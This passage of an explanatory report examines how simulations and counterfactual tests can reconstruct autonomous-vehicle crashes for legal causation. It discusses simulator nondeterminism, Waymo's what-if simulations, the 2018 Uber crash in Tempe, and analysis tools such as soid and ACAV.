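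A generated scene can look convincing and still be wrong, which is dangerous in a reconstruction. If the model makes a child emerge from behind an SUV half a second too early, a car at 17 mph has almost four metres more in which to stop. Waymo's engineers can control the positions of road users in the simulation, so an analyst could fix the child to a path measured from surveillance video. The lidar returns from her would still be an estimate by the model. In an interview with Axios, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". He was criticising rivals' reliance on end-to-end driving systems, but the warning applies equally to a model that generates evidence.

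Companies do measure how realistic their simulators are. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waabi reports a "realism score" of 99.7 percent, from its own tests of whether its software drives the same way in simulation as on the road. Waymo cites internal benchmarks. A high average over many drives is reassuring about ordinary traffic, but crashes are rare and odd, and the remaining 0.3 percent could easily include the one in dispute. (What a court should require before it believes a simulation is a separate question.)

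### Do the other road users react?

The analyst also has to decide what everyone else in the scene would have done. The simplest choice is to keep them on their recorded paths. Zhou did this when he put Apollo in the rear car of reconstructed rear-end crashes and made the car in front follow a predetermined path. That is reasonable for a driver who has no reason to respond to a car behind, or for a child who runs out from behind an SUV and doesn't see the car coming.

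Even a fixed path needs some guesswork beyond the moment of the recorded collision. The recording shows where the girl in Santa Monica went until the car hit her, but her movement after that reflects the impact. If a simulated car arrives half a second later, the analyst has to estimate where she would have been had she not been hit. At a running speed of 3 metres per second, she would be a metre and a half further across the road, which might put her clear of the car or directly in front of it.

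Fixed paths give unrealistic results when other people would have responded to the simulated change. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe a hypothetical case in which a Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If an analyst simulates the Waymo car continuing to slow, the car behind stays on its recorded path and drives through it.

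The analyst can replace the recorded path with a model of how a driver responds, but the result may then depend on the model's reaction time. Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 15 metres apart. The first brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², and the second brakes just as hard after a delay. The second car stops in time if its driver reacts within one second, but hits the first at about 12 mph if the driver takes 1.2 seconds. Both reaction times are ordinary, so an expert who reports only one of them has chosen whether the cars collide. A better approach is to run the scene across a realistic range of reaction times and report how often the cars collide.

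A company defending its software may want the simulated driver behind its car to react slowly, because this makes earlier or harder braking look dangerous. But it may prefer alert drivers when it wants to show that a manoeuvre its car actually made was safe. The other side should therefore ask whether the company's expert used the same model of human drivers throughout.

### Why identical inputs can give different results

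Two runs of the same scene with the same software can end differently. Timing is one cause, as Huai and colleagues found with Apollo, and parallel hardware is another. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. A graphics processor splits a calculation among thousands of threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. Most of the differences are tiny, but even a tiny one can change whether the car brakes or continues.

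Some of the variation is deliberate. Simulators use random numbers for traffic and sensor noise, which an analyst can make repeatable by fixing the seed. Some driving policies also choose their actions partly at random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a system whose learned policy can produce different actions when repeating a task from the same starting conditions. Each action changes what the system perceives next, so the runs diverge further. If a car's policy works like this and nobody logged the seed, the reproduction check can show only how often the policy would have taken the logged action.

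Game engines add further problems because their designers care more about smooth graphics than repeatability. Some engines change the length of each physics step to suit the computer's speed. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) used fixed steps in CARLA and ran six simple scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each, with cars and pedestrians following set routes. Positions deviated from the average path by up to 59 centimetres when a car hit a pedestrian, and by up to 7 centimetres in scenes with cars but no collision.

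The variation stayed within a centimetre when the computer ran at no more than 75 percent of its capacity and the researchers ignored everything after the collision. This is encouraging for anyone who only needs to know whether a car hit someone and how fast it was going, but simulations of where the victim ended up are less reliable.

Rare deviations are also easy to miss. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. An analyst who ran that scene ten times would have a 97 percent chance of seeing no such deviation.

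The differences can be much larger when a learned policy is driving. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran an end-to-end network through 220 scenes in CARLA, ten times each. In 96 of the scenes, or 43.6 percent, the number or type of violations changed between runs. In one scene, another car sometimes got ahead of the test car, cut in and caused a severe collision, and sometimes stayed behind it and caused a mild one. Nearly all the runs began to differ within the first three sets of sensor data, which suggests that the differences came mostly from how CARLA set up each scene.

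A second simulator, MetaDrive, gave results that changed between runs in only 3 of 1,000 scenes. It was running a much simpler driving program in simpler scenes, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the simulators, but they do show that heavy variation is avoidable. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also found that changing outcomes were common across two simulators and five test set-ups. They trained a classifier to identify unreliable tests from fewer runs. That makes sense for a developer with thousands of scenes to test, but in a lawsuit about one crash it is safer to do the extra runs.

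Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of each scene, and more if the results vary. Ten is too few to establish that a crash would not have happened. If a modified version avoids the collision in all ten runs, its true collision rate in that simulator could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The analyst needs about 300 runs without a collision to lower that limit to 1 percent. The version that crashed needs just as many runs so the court can compare the two rates.

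Repetition can't correct an error that every run shares. If the analyst has overestimated the grip of the tyres, all 300 runs will give a stopping distance that is too short. For the same reason, if a modified version avoids the crash in 60 percent of runs, that doesn't show it would have a 60 percent chance of avoiding it on the real road. One partial remedy, described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), is to run each test in more than one simulator and look for failures that appear in all of them. This would expose errors specific to one simulator, but not a mistake in the measurements that the analyst enters into all of them.

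### Waymo's "what if" simulations

Waymo has used this kind of simulation for years to study crashes that a test driver may have prevented. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo studied 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained drivers on board, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Whenever a driver took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not.

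The simulation began with the car's position and motion just before the takeover. Waymo then fed the recorded sensor data to the 2019 software version that had been in the car and calculated the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. It chose that version because its engineers had improved later ones with lessons from those same takeovers, so a later version could have given a misleading picture of how the cars drove at the time. A crash investigator has the same reason to start with the version that was in the car during the crash.

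Waymo next checked whether the simulated car overlapped with anyone's recorded path. If it did, Waymo replaced that person's recorded behaviour with a model of human collision avoidance and ran the scene again. In more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact. Waymo reported 29 simulated contacts, most of them from the remaining takeovers, and 18 real ones. More than three fifths of the contacts were therefore model predictions.

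In the only simulated head-on collision, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver would not have reacted, because the driving suggested someone badly impaired or exhausted. That assumption seems fair, and it counted against Waymo, because an alert driver might have avoided the collision.

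The first check could also have missed some crashes, because a recorded path includes any evasive action that another driver took after the test driver intervened. If someone swerved in response to the test driver, their recorded path might not overlap with the simulated car's, even though they would have had no reason to swerve in the simulation. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive" and note that later models of human behaviour might give different results.

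When the car departs from the original route in Waymo's current simulations, the world model generates what the cameras and lidar would have recorded, so the simulation no longer depends on recorded sensor data. Engineers can therefore start from a real drive and test, for example, whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. The surrounding traffic now reacts to the car throughout. Another program, which Waymo calls the Critic, evaluates the driving and checks it for weaknesses.

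Waymo built these tools to train and test its software, and they suit that purpose well, but an injured person's expert would need to know which parts of a simulated crash came from the log and which from the world model. Waymo says it develops the driving software, the simulator and the Critic together. This is efficient, but all three might have the same weakness. If the footage used to develop them contained too few children running out between parked cars, the simulator might simulate such children unrealistically, the driving software might avoid them easily, and the Critic might not flag a problem.

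## What did replay show in the 2018 Tempe crash?

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system that Uber had developed and installed was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, while Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists, to a fraction of a second, how the software labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. It also reports two simulations, one by Uber and one by Volvo, in which different software avoided the crash or made it much less severe.

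### What the log recorded

Uber gave investigators the car's recorded data and a playback of the moments before the crash. A playback displays what the software stored at the time and doesn't run the software again, so the investigators had to rely on Uber's records. They checked the speeds against those in Volvo's own recording modules, and they matched. They had no second record of the labels and predicted paths, because Volvo's detection system was off. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the three-person group that handled this evidence consisted of the NTSB's investigator, an Uber executive and a senior Volvo adviser.

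| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
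| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car's radar first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, so range was not the problem. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to travel along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

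Whenever the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's past positions and treated her as a stationary object. If the label lasted long enough for the software to build a new history, it predicted that she would travel up the lane like the rest of the traffic. Neither prediction had her crossing the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of her, the direction she was walking in, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

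Uber's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted Herzberg's crossing from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never labelled her one. The NTSB attributes the mislabelling to the absence of a crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with its own description of the design, in which crosswalks affected the path the software predicted for a pedestrian, not whether it recognised one. The mislabelling is the part of the failure most likely to have come from training, and the part the NTSB explained least. By contrast, the rule that discarded her history is easy to state, and Uber later changed it.

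Uber also could not say that the scene was unforeseeable. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators said they routinely encountered people crossing between junctions, and their training included dummies that simulated jaywalkers.

The software did not brake when it detected the emergency because Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for any hazard that needed harder or more sudden braking than the system's limits allowed. During the pause, the software checked that the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to take over, though the car gave no alert. Uber said it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. After the pause, the system would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car's speed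 fell from 44 to 39 mph mostly because the software had earlier planned to slow for a right turn at the next junction.

### How late could the car have braked?

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the stopping distance. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² per second (its jerk limit), so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. A car travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s) covers about 25 metres in that time and slows by 4.9 m/s. Stopping from the remaining 14.8 m/s takes 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16 metres, for a total of about 41 metres.

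When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point where it hit her. With a correct prediction at that moment, the system could have stopped the car within its own limits. The last moment when it could have done so was about 2.2 seconds before impact.

The table gives results for different starting times and braking limits, assuming that the speed changed steadily between log entries, that the brakes responded to each command without delay, and that Herzberg was still in the way when the car arrived. The 0.92 g (9 m/s²) limit is the police estimate of how hard the Volvo could brake on that road.

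| Braking begins | Distance left | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s before impact | 50 m | Uber's limits: 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | Stops about 8 m short |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Uber's limits | Hits her at about 35 mph |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 7 m/s², jerk 20 m/s³ | Hits her at about 23 mph |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 0.92 g at once | Stops less than 2 m short |
| 0.2 s | 3.5 m | 0.92 g at once | Hits her at about 36 mph |

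If Uber had removed only the one-second pause, the jerk limit would still have kept the brakes from reaching full strength, and the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. An expert who blamed only the pause, which looks like the worst feature of the design, would have had trouble showing that it made much difference. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

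Even at 0.92 g, the car would have had less than a tenth of a second to spare at the 1.2-second mark, so small corrections to the log matter. The NTSB's preliminary report had put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact, according to METRO Magazine, and the car covered almost two metres in that extra tenth of a second.

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who predicted more product claims against manufacturers, used those preliminary figures in Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash From Being Fatal* to calculate that constant braking at 6.5 m/s² from about 25 metres would have cut the impact speed to 15 mph. His arithmetic is right if the brakes reach full strength immediately. From the 22 metres implied by the final log, the same braking would have cut it to about 20 mph.

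The car could also have missed her by slowing down without stopping. Tempe police calculated that Herzberg needed another 2.1 feet to get clear of the Volvo, according to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*. At the walking speed the police used, she would have covered that distance in a little under half a second. Braking within Uber's limits, starting about two seconds before impact, would have delayed the car long enough.

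### Uber's rerun with newer software

NTSB investigators asked Uber how its changes since the crash would have affected the outcome. Besides the braking changes, Uber's software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted her path. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

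Four seconds before impact, the car was nearly 80 metres from the pedestrian and could have stopped with steady braking of about 2.6 m/s², well within even the old braking limits. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the new software would have recognised her that early.

The two NTSB documents describe the test differently. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to the final report, Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash, with "all environmental features and known pedestrian positions". Running the original sensor data would have been a strong test, because the software would have had to recognise Herzberg from the same radar, lidar and camera data that the old version had mislabelled. If Uber placed a modelled pedestrian in a reconstructed scene, that pedestrian might have been much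 easier to recognise than a woman walking behind a bicycle at night.

The 88 metres is also shorter than the about 107 metres at which the old system's radar first detected something. So the new software's reported advantage was in recognising Herzberg and predicting her path, which fits the failure recorded in the log.

The test has other weaknesses. Uber changed several things at once, so the result can't show which change mattered. Its engineers had also known about this crash for six months, so the new version may have done unusually well in this scene. The NTSB's account mentions no check that the March version reproduced the original labels in the same simulation. (Whether a later improvement proves that the earlier version was defective is a separate question.)

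### Volvo's 20 versions of the crash

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated what they would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with walking speeds and crossing angles based on the car's video. In each one, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed and the driver did nothing. The simulated system detected at 50 metres that she was on a collision path, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact.

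The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was right to vary her movement, since nobody knew her exact path. But 17 out of 20 is not the probability that the car would have missed her, because Volvo chose the variations and the NTSB does not say how likely each one was.

The larger problem is that Volvo assumed ideal sensor operation, so the simulation did not test whether the system would have detected Herzberg in time, at night and behind a bicycle, which was one of the main things in doubt. The three slower collisions are also hard to reconcile with the system's specifications. The NTSB says the system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. From about 43.5 mph, that would leave an impact speed of at least 13 mph. The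 specifications may be conservative, and the road would have allowed harder braking, but the NTSB does not explain the difference.

Physical tests give Volvo's result some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In an earlier test by the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of braking system avoided a crossing adult dummy at up to 37 mph. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also thought the system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. It is fairly safe to conclude that leaving Volvo's system on would have reduced the harm, but the precise impact speed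 is much less certain.

However, Uber could not simply have left Volvo's emergency braking on. Both companies said it was incompatible with Uber's driving system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which command should take priority, so both systems could run together. This is good evidence that the change was practicable, although it required engineering work.

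### Was she too hard to see?

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, gave the first public judgement, based on video. She said the collision would have been difficult to avoid in any driving mode because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). She then told another newspaper that it was "unavoidable". When the police released the dashcam footage two days later, Fortune (2018) pointed out that Herzberg was already in the middle of the road when the car hit her. Experts quoted by KQED said Uber's sensors should have detected her.

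In the footage, Herzberg's shoes appear about two seconds before impact, and the rest of her appears later. A camera can record a street as much darker than a person would see it, and NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video. A reconstruction that based the driver's view on this footage would have made Vasquez's task look far harder than it was.

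Four nights after the crash, police tested visibility under the same street lighting. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood holding a bicycle at several points along Herzberg's likely path. Another officer drove the crashed Volvo towards her at 5 mph and reported seeing her from 637 feet away. At 44 mph, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance. The test shows that darkness did not hide Herzberg, but it does not show when an ordinary driver would have noticed her, because the officer at the wheel was driving slowly and knew there was somebody to look for.

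The police later used a much shorter distance. According to Phoenix New Times, they concluded that 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet, and that braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds. She would have walked 2.64 feet in that time, slightly more than the 2.1 feet she needed, so they called the crash avoidable.

The margin was only about six and a half inches. A driver at 40 mph who sees Herzberg at 143 feet, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.92 g reaches her about 0.58 seconds later than without braking, which is close to the police figure. With a reaction time of 1.6 seconds, the delay falls to about 0.37 seconds, and she doesn't get clear. A press account in the AI Incident Database reports a police result with a much larger margin, in which an attentive operator reacts at 143 feet and stops 42.6 feet short of her. The two accounts seem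 to differ over whether the driver first sees Herzberg at 143 feet or has already begun to respond by then.

Even so, the police report called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to The Star's *Uber driver was streaming Hulu show just before self-driving car crash* (2018). Tempe police chief Moir later conceded that perhaps she should have worded her remark differently (Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*).

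The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still coming round a long bend. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight, 243 feet away from her, and she had just entered the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that a driver could still have stopped in time if they began braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

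That appears to be too strict. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the time the car takes to stop, about 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would at full speed in the same time. The driver could therefore have started braking as late as about 1.2 seconds before impact, which allows roughly 2.7 seconds on the straight, less the time the brakes needed to build up force. Despite Marchant and Bazzi's doubts, the site tests and the braking distances suggest that an attentive driver would probably have avoided hitting her.

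Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, disagrees with much of this. On his website, Visual Expert, he argues that the police estimates of both sight distance and reaction time are badly flawed. His criticism has some force because a difference of a tenth of a second can change the police result. It weakens the NTSB's conclusion less, because that conclusion leaves a driver more time.

### What the NTSB blamed

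The car's inward-facing camera shows Vasquez looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Records from a video service showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

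The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the camera footage that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

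The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the software, but its findings do. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. It also found that the system's design, which prevented braking when a crash was unavoidable, had made testing more dangerous.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green calls it inexplicable that the NTSB named Vasquez as the probable cause after correctly describing how vigilance inevitably fades over dozens of uneventful trips. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. His objection is reasonable, because Uber's design depended on attention that the NTSB itself says people are very poor at sustaining. But Vasquez was also streaming a programme against company rules, which is more than a lapse of vigilance.

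In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but recommended further investigation of Vasquez. She said this should include an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night (Fortune (2019)).

None of this established whether Uber's software was legally defective. Federal law bars the use of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages from that accident, so a claimant could not have used the published timeline as proof. An expert would have had to reconstruct it from the evidence, most of which came from Uber.

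## How do counterfactual tests find what caused the crash?

Uber made several software changes at once before rerunning the Tempe crash, so the rerun could not show which one mattered. To find a cause, a counterfactual test must change only one thing.

### The but-for test

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. Every crash has many. If a driverless car hits a cyclist at a junction, the but-for causes may include the car's failure to brake, the cyclist's decision to cross, and the car's late departure from its depot, since a car that had left ten seconds earlier would already have been through the junction. But-for causation alone isn't enough to make someone liable. Courts generally don't hold anyone liable for a coincidence like the late departure, because leaving late doesn't make a collision any more likely.

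The computer scientist Judea Pearl described three steps for answering a but-for question about a past event: abduction, action and prediction. For a crash, the analyst first uses the log to estimate uncertain details of the scene, such as how fast the pedestrian was walking and how well the tyres gripped the road. Many combinations of values usually fit the log, so the analyst keeps a large sample of them. The analyst then changes one thing, such as the driving policy, and runs each version of the scene forward.

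The first step ties the answer to this particular crash, and researchers often skip it. Oh and Lee (2026) point out in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* that much work on "counterfactual" driving models only predicts how a different action would play out from the current view. Such a prediction applies to scenes of a certain kind, but a court wants to know whether a different action would have spared this pedestrian, given everything the log shows about her, including that the car hit her.

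### The probability of necessity

Because many reconstructions fit the log, the answer is a probability. Pearl's *probability of necessity* is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both the cause and the harm did occur:

PN = P(no crash with the changed policy | the recorded policy drove and the crash happened)

In an invented example, an analyst builds 1,000 reconstructions that fit the log up to the moment of impact. The recorded policy crashes in 940 of them. The real car did crash, so the other 60 must be wrong somewhere, and the analyst discards them. A changed policy avoids the crash in 846 of the remaining 940, so the probability of necessity is 846 ÷ 940, or 0.90.

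A civil claimant generally needs a probability above one half. The 0.90 here is well above that, but it was calculated by treating all 940 reconstructions as equally likely. Suppose the pedestrian is running in 150 of them, including all 94 in which the changed policy still crashes. If a bystander's video then shows that she was running, only those 150 count. The changed policy avoids the crash in 56 of them, so the probability falls to 0.37.

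The analyst also has to run both policies in the same reconstructions and compare the outcomes in each one. Suppose an expert reports only that the recorded policy crashed in 940 of the 1,000 reconstructions and another policy crashed in 500. The second policy avoided a crash in 500, but the recorded policy might also have avoided a crash in up to 60 of those. The probability of necessity could then be anything from 440 ÷ 940 to 500 ÷ 940, or 0.47 to 0.53, so nobody can tell from the totals alone whether it is above or below one half.

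The figure is also valid only if the simulator is accurate, and it depends on what replaces the recorded policy. For example, a policy that kept the vehicle in the depot would score 1.00 because the vehicle would never reach the crash site.

### What to change

Changing the scene shows what the policy was responding to. If the car doesn't crash when the analyst reruns the scene in daylight, darkness was a but-for cause, which is a reason to examine the perception software. The result doesn't prove a defect, because the company didn't cause the darkness. An analyst could also have tested the NTSB's view that Uber's software mislabelled Herzberg because there was no crosswalk, by adding one to the scene and checking whether the labels improved.

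Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, changed the behaviour of cars near one driven by a learned merging policy. They made each nearby car brake, hold its speed or accelerate, regardless of what the others did, and simulated the next second. The learned policy responded to every car around it, while the rule-based cars responded only to the car ahead in their lane. That did not mean the learned policy responded well, since it still collided in 48 percent of its runs after training.

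Changing an internal output can locate the fault within the software. In a modular system like Uber's, an analyst could replace the shifting labels with "pedestrian" throughout and run the rest of the software unchanged. If the car then stopped, the mislabelling was a but-for cause of the crash. If it still hit her, the later stages would have failed even with the right label.

An analyst usually can't test a pure end-to-end network by correcting a label, because it has none. Its internal state consists of many numbers, and nobody can identify the ones that represent a pedestrian reliably enough for an experiment. An analyst can alter some of the numbers, but this may produce a combination that no real scene would. Some networks also produce a readable list of objects, which an analyst can correct. But if the planner also receives other information, correcting the list leaves the rest of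 the error in place.

Replacing the whole policy works with any design. It can show that the crash was avoidable and support a claim that a better design existed, but it doesn't show which difference between the policies mattered. Retraining makes this harder because training is partly random, so two networks trained on the same data can differ. To test the effect of adding a thousand night scenes to the training data, an engineer would have to train several networks with the extra scenes and several without them.

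### Questioning the program with a solver

A simulation tries one scene at a time, so it can miss an exception. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, soid, that covers a whole range of scenes at once. It follows every path the car's decision program could take for inputs in that range and turns them into a logical formula. The investigator's question then goes to a solver, which either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that there are none. The investigator can ask whether at least one scene in the range would have led to a certain decision (a "might" question) or whether every scene would have (a "would" question).

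Judson and colleagues tried counterfactual testing on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way enters a junction because another car is signalling a right turn, but the other car goes straight on and they collide. The researchers trained three versions of the first car's driving policy. The standard version was penalised for crashing, the impatient one was rewarded only for speed, and the "pathological" one was rewarded for causing crashes. All three entered the junction, so investigators could not use the log to tell which was which.

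The solver's answers distinguished the three cars. The investigator first asked whether each car would have entered regardless of what the other car was signalling. The answer was no for the standard car and yes for the impatient and pathological cars. When the investigator let the other car's position vary as well, the impatient car still always entered, but the pathological car sometimes waited. The solver took about eight seconds to answer each question about signals and between two and five minutes for each one about position.

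These answers are proofs, which no number of simulation runs can provide. They also cover the ordinary code around the learned model. In a second test, a medical program passed pounds and inches to a sound model that expected kilograms and metres. Testing the model alone would have missed this error.

But soid holds the surroundings fixed while the program makes its decision. It can prove that the car would have waited, but someone still has to simulate what would have happened next. It also assumes that the program always does the same thing with the same inputs. Its biggest limitation is that it did not support deep neural networks, so it could not have tested the policy in a modern driverless car.

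### Looking for the error in the log

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) looks for errors without rerunning anything, by comparing what the software predicted with what the recording shows happened next. The tool first removes the parts of the recording unrelated to the crash. It then picks out moments when the car may have broken rules drawn from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook, for example by deciding to overtake at a junction.

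At each of these moments, ACAV checks whether the software wrongly ignored another vehicle or mispredicted its path. If the prediction was right, ACAV checks the driving decision and then the planned speed. If the plan would have avoided a collision, it checks whether the car failed to follow the plan, perhaps because it skidded.

Sun and colleagues ran ACAV on 110 simulated crashes of Apollo, and it found at least one error in 103 of them. The other seven were minor scrapes. Across the 103 crashes, the five kinds of error appeared 264 times, or about 2.6 per crash. Apollo failed to follow its plan in every one of the 103, because all the crashes happened in rain or snow.

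Sun and colleagues call these errors "causal events", but ACAV never tests whether the crash would have happened without them. They tested ACAV on 1,206 crashes of Apollo versions in which they had planted faults, and it correctly identified 96 percent of the prediction faults and 86 percent of the planning faults. In that test, an error counted as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. This rule is questionable for a real crash, because a prediction error in only the last half-second may be fatal even if another that lasted two seconds was harmless.

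It would be safer to treat ACAV's output as a shortlist of possible causes, which an analyst could test by correcting each error in turn and rerunning the crash. The method also needs detailed logs. When Sun and colleagues tried it on Autoware, whose messages lacked two of the fields it uses, it could not find the corresponding kinds of error. A pure end-to-end network might give it almost nothing to compare.

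### Could the car have avoided it?

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) describes a test meant to separate collisions that reveal a weakness in a planner from those that no planner could have escaped. After each simulated collision, the researchers rewound the scene by two seconds and tried up to 100 combinations of the planner's settings. If none avoided the collision, they handed the car to a different policy that chose the action that seemed least likely to end in one.

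The 60,000 tests at junctions produced 511 collisions. Different settings would have avoided 241 of them, and the substitute policy would have avoided another 136. The remaining 134 counted as unavoidable. In one avoidable case, the car braked for a vehicle that had stopped at a corner, then sped up again and hit it because the planner's field of view was too narrow. Widening the field of view should have prevented that collision, though it could have made the car drive worse elsewhere.

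The planner was rule-based and had three adjustable settings. A learned policy has millions of weights, so the equivalent experiment would usually be to swap in another policy.

The results depend heavily on the two-second rewind. A car that enters a junction too fast may have no escape in the last two seconds, although slowing down three seconds earlier would have been easy. "Unavoidable" therefore means only that the search found no escape in those two seconds. The test can also make a crash look easier to avoid than it was, because one of 100 combinations may avoid a particular collision by luck. A claimant who relies on such a combination would still have to show that a sensible engineer might have chosen it beforehand.

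### Similar scenes, and scenes unlike anything real

A single crash can't show whether a policy has a general weakness or met an unlucky combination of circumstances, so an analyst can test the policy in similar scenes, varying the pedestrian's speed, position, clothing and timing. If the policy hits her in 180 of 200 variants that another policy handles easily, it has a systematic weakness. If it hits her in only three, all within a narrow band of walking speeds, the crash looks more like a one-off. The policy may still have caused it, but a claimant would find it harder to argue that the design was unreasonable.

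The reconstructions used to calculate the probability of necessity cover uncertainty about what happened, as Volvo's 20 variations of Herzberg's walk did. A neighbourhood, by contrast, deliberately includes scenes that did not happen. If an expert mixes the two, easy scenes could make a damning result look weaker.

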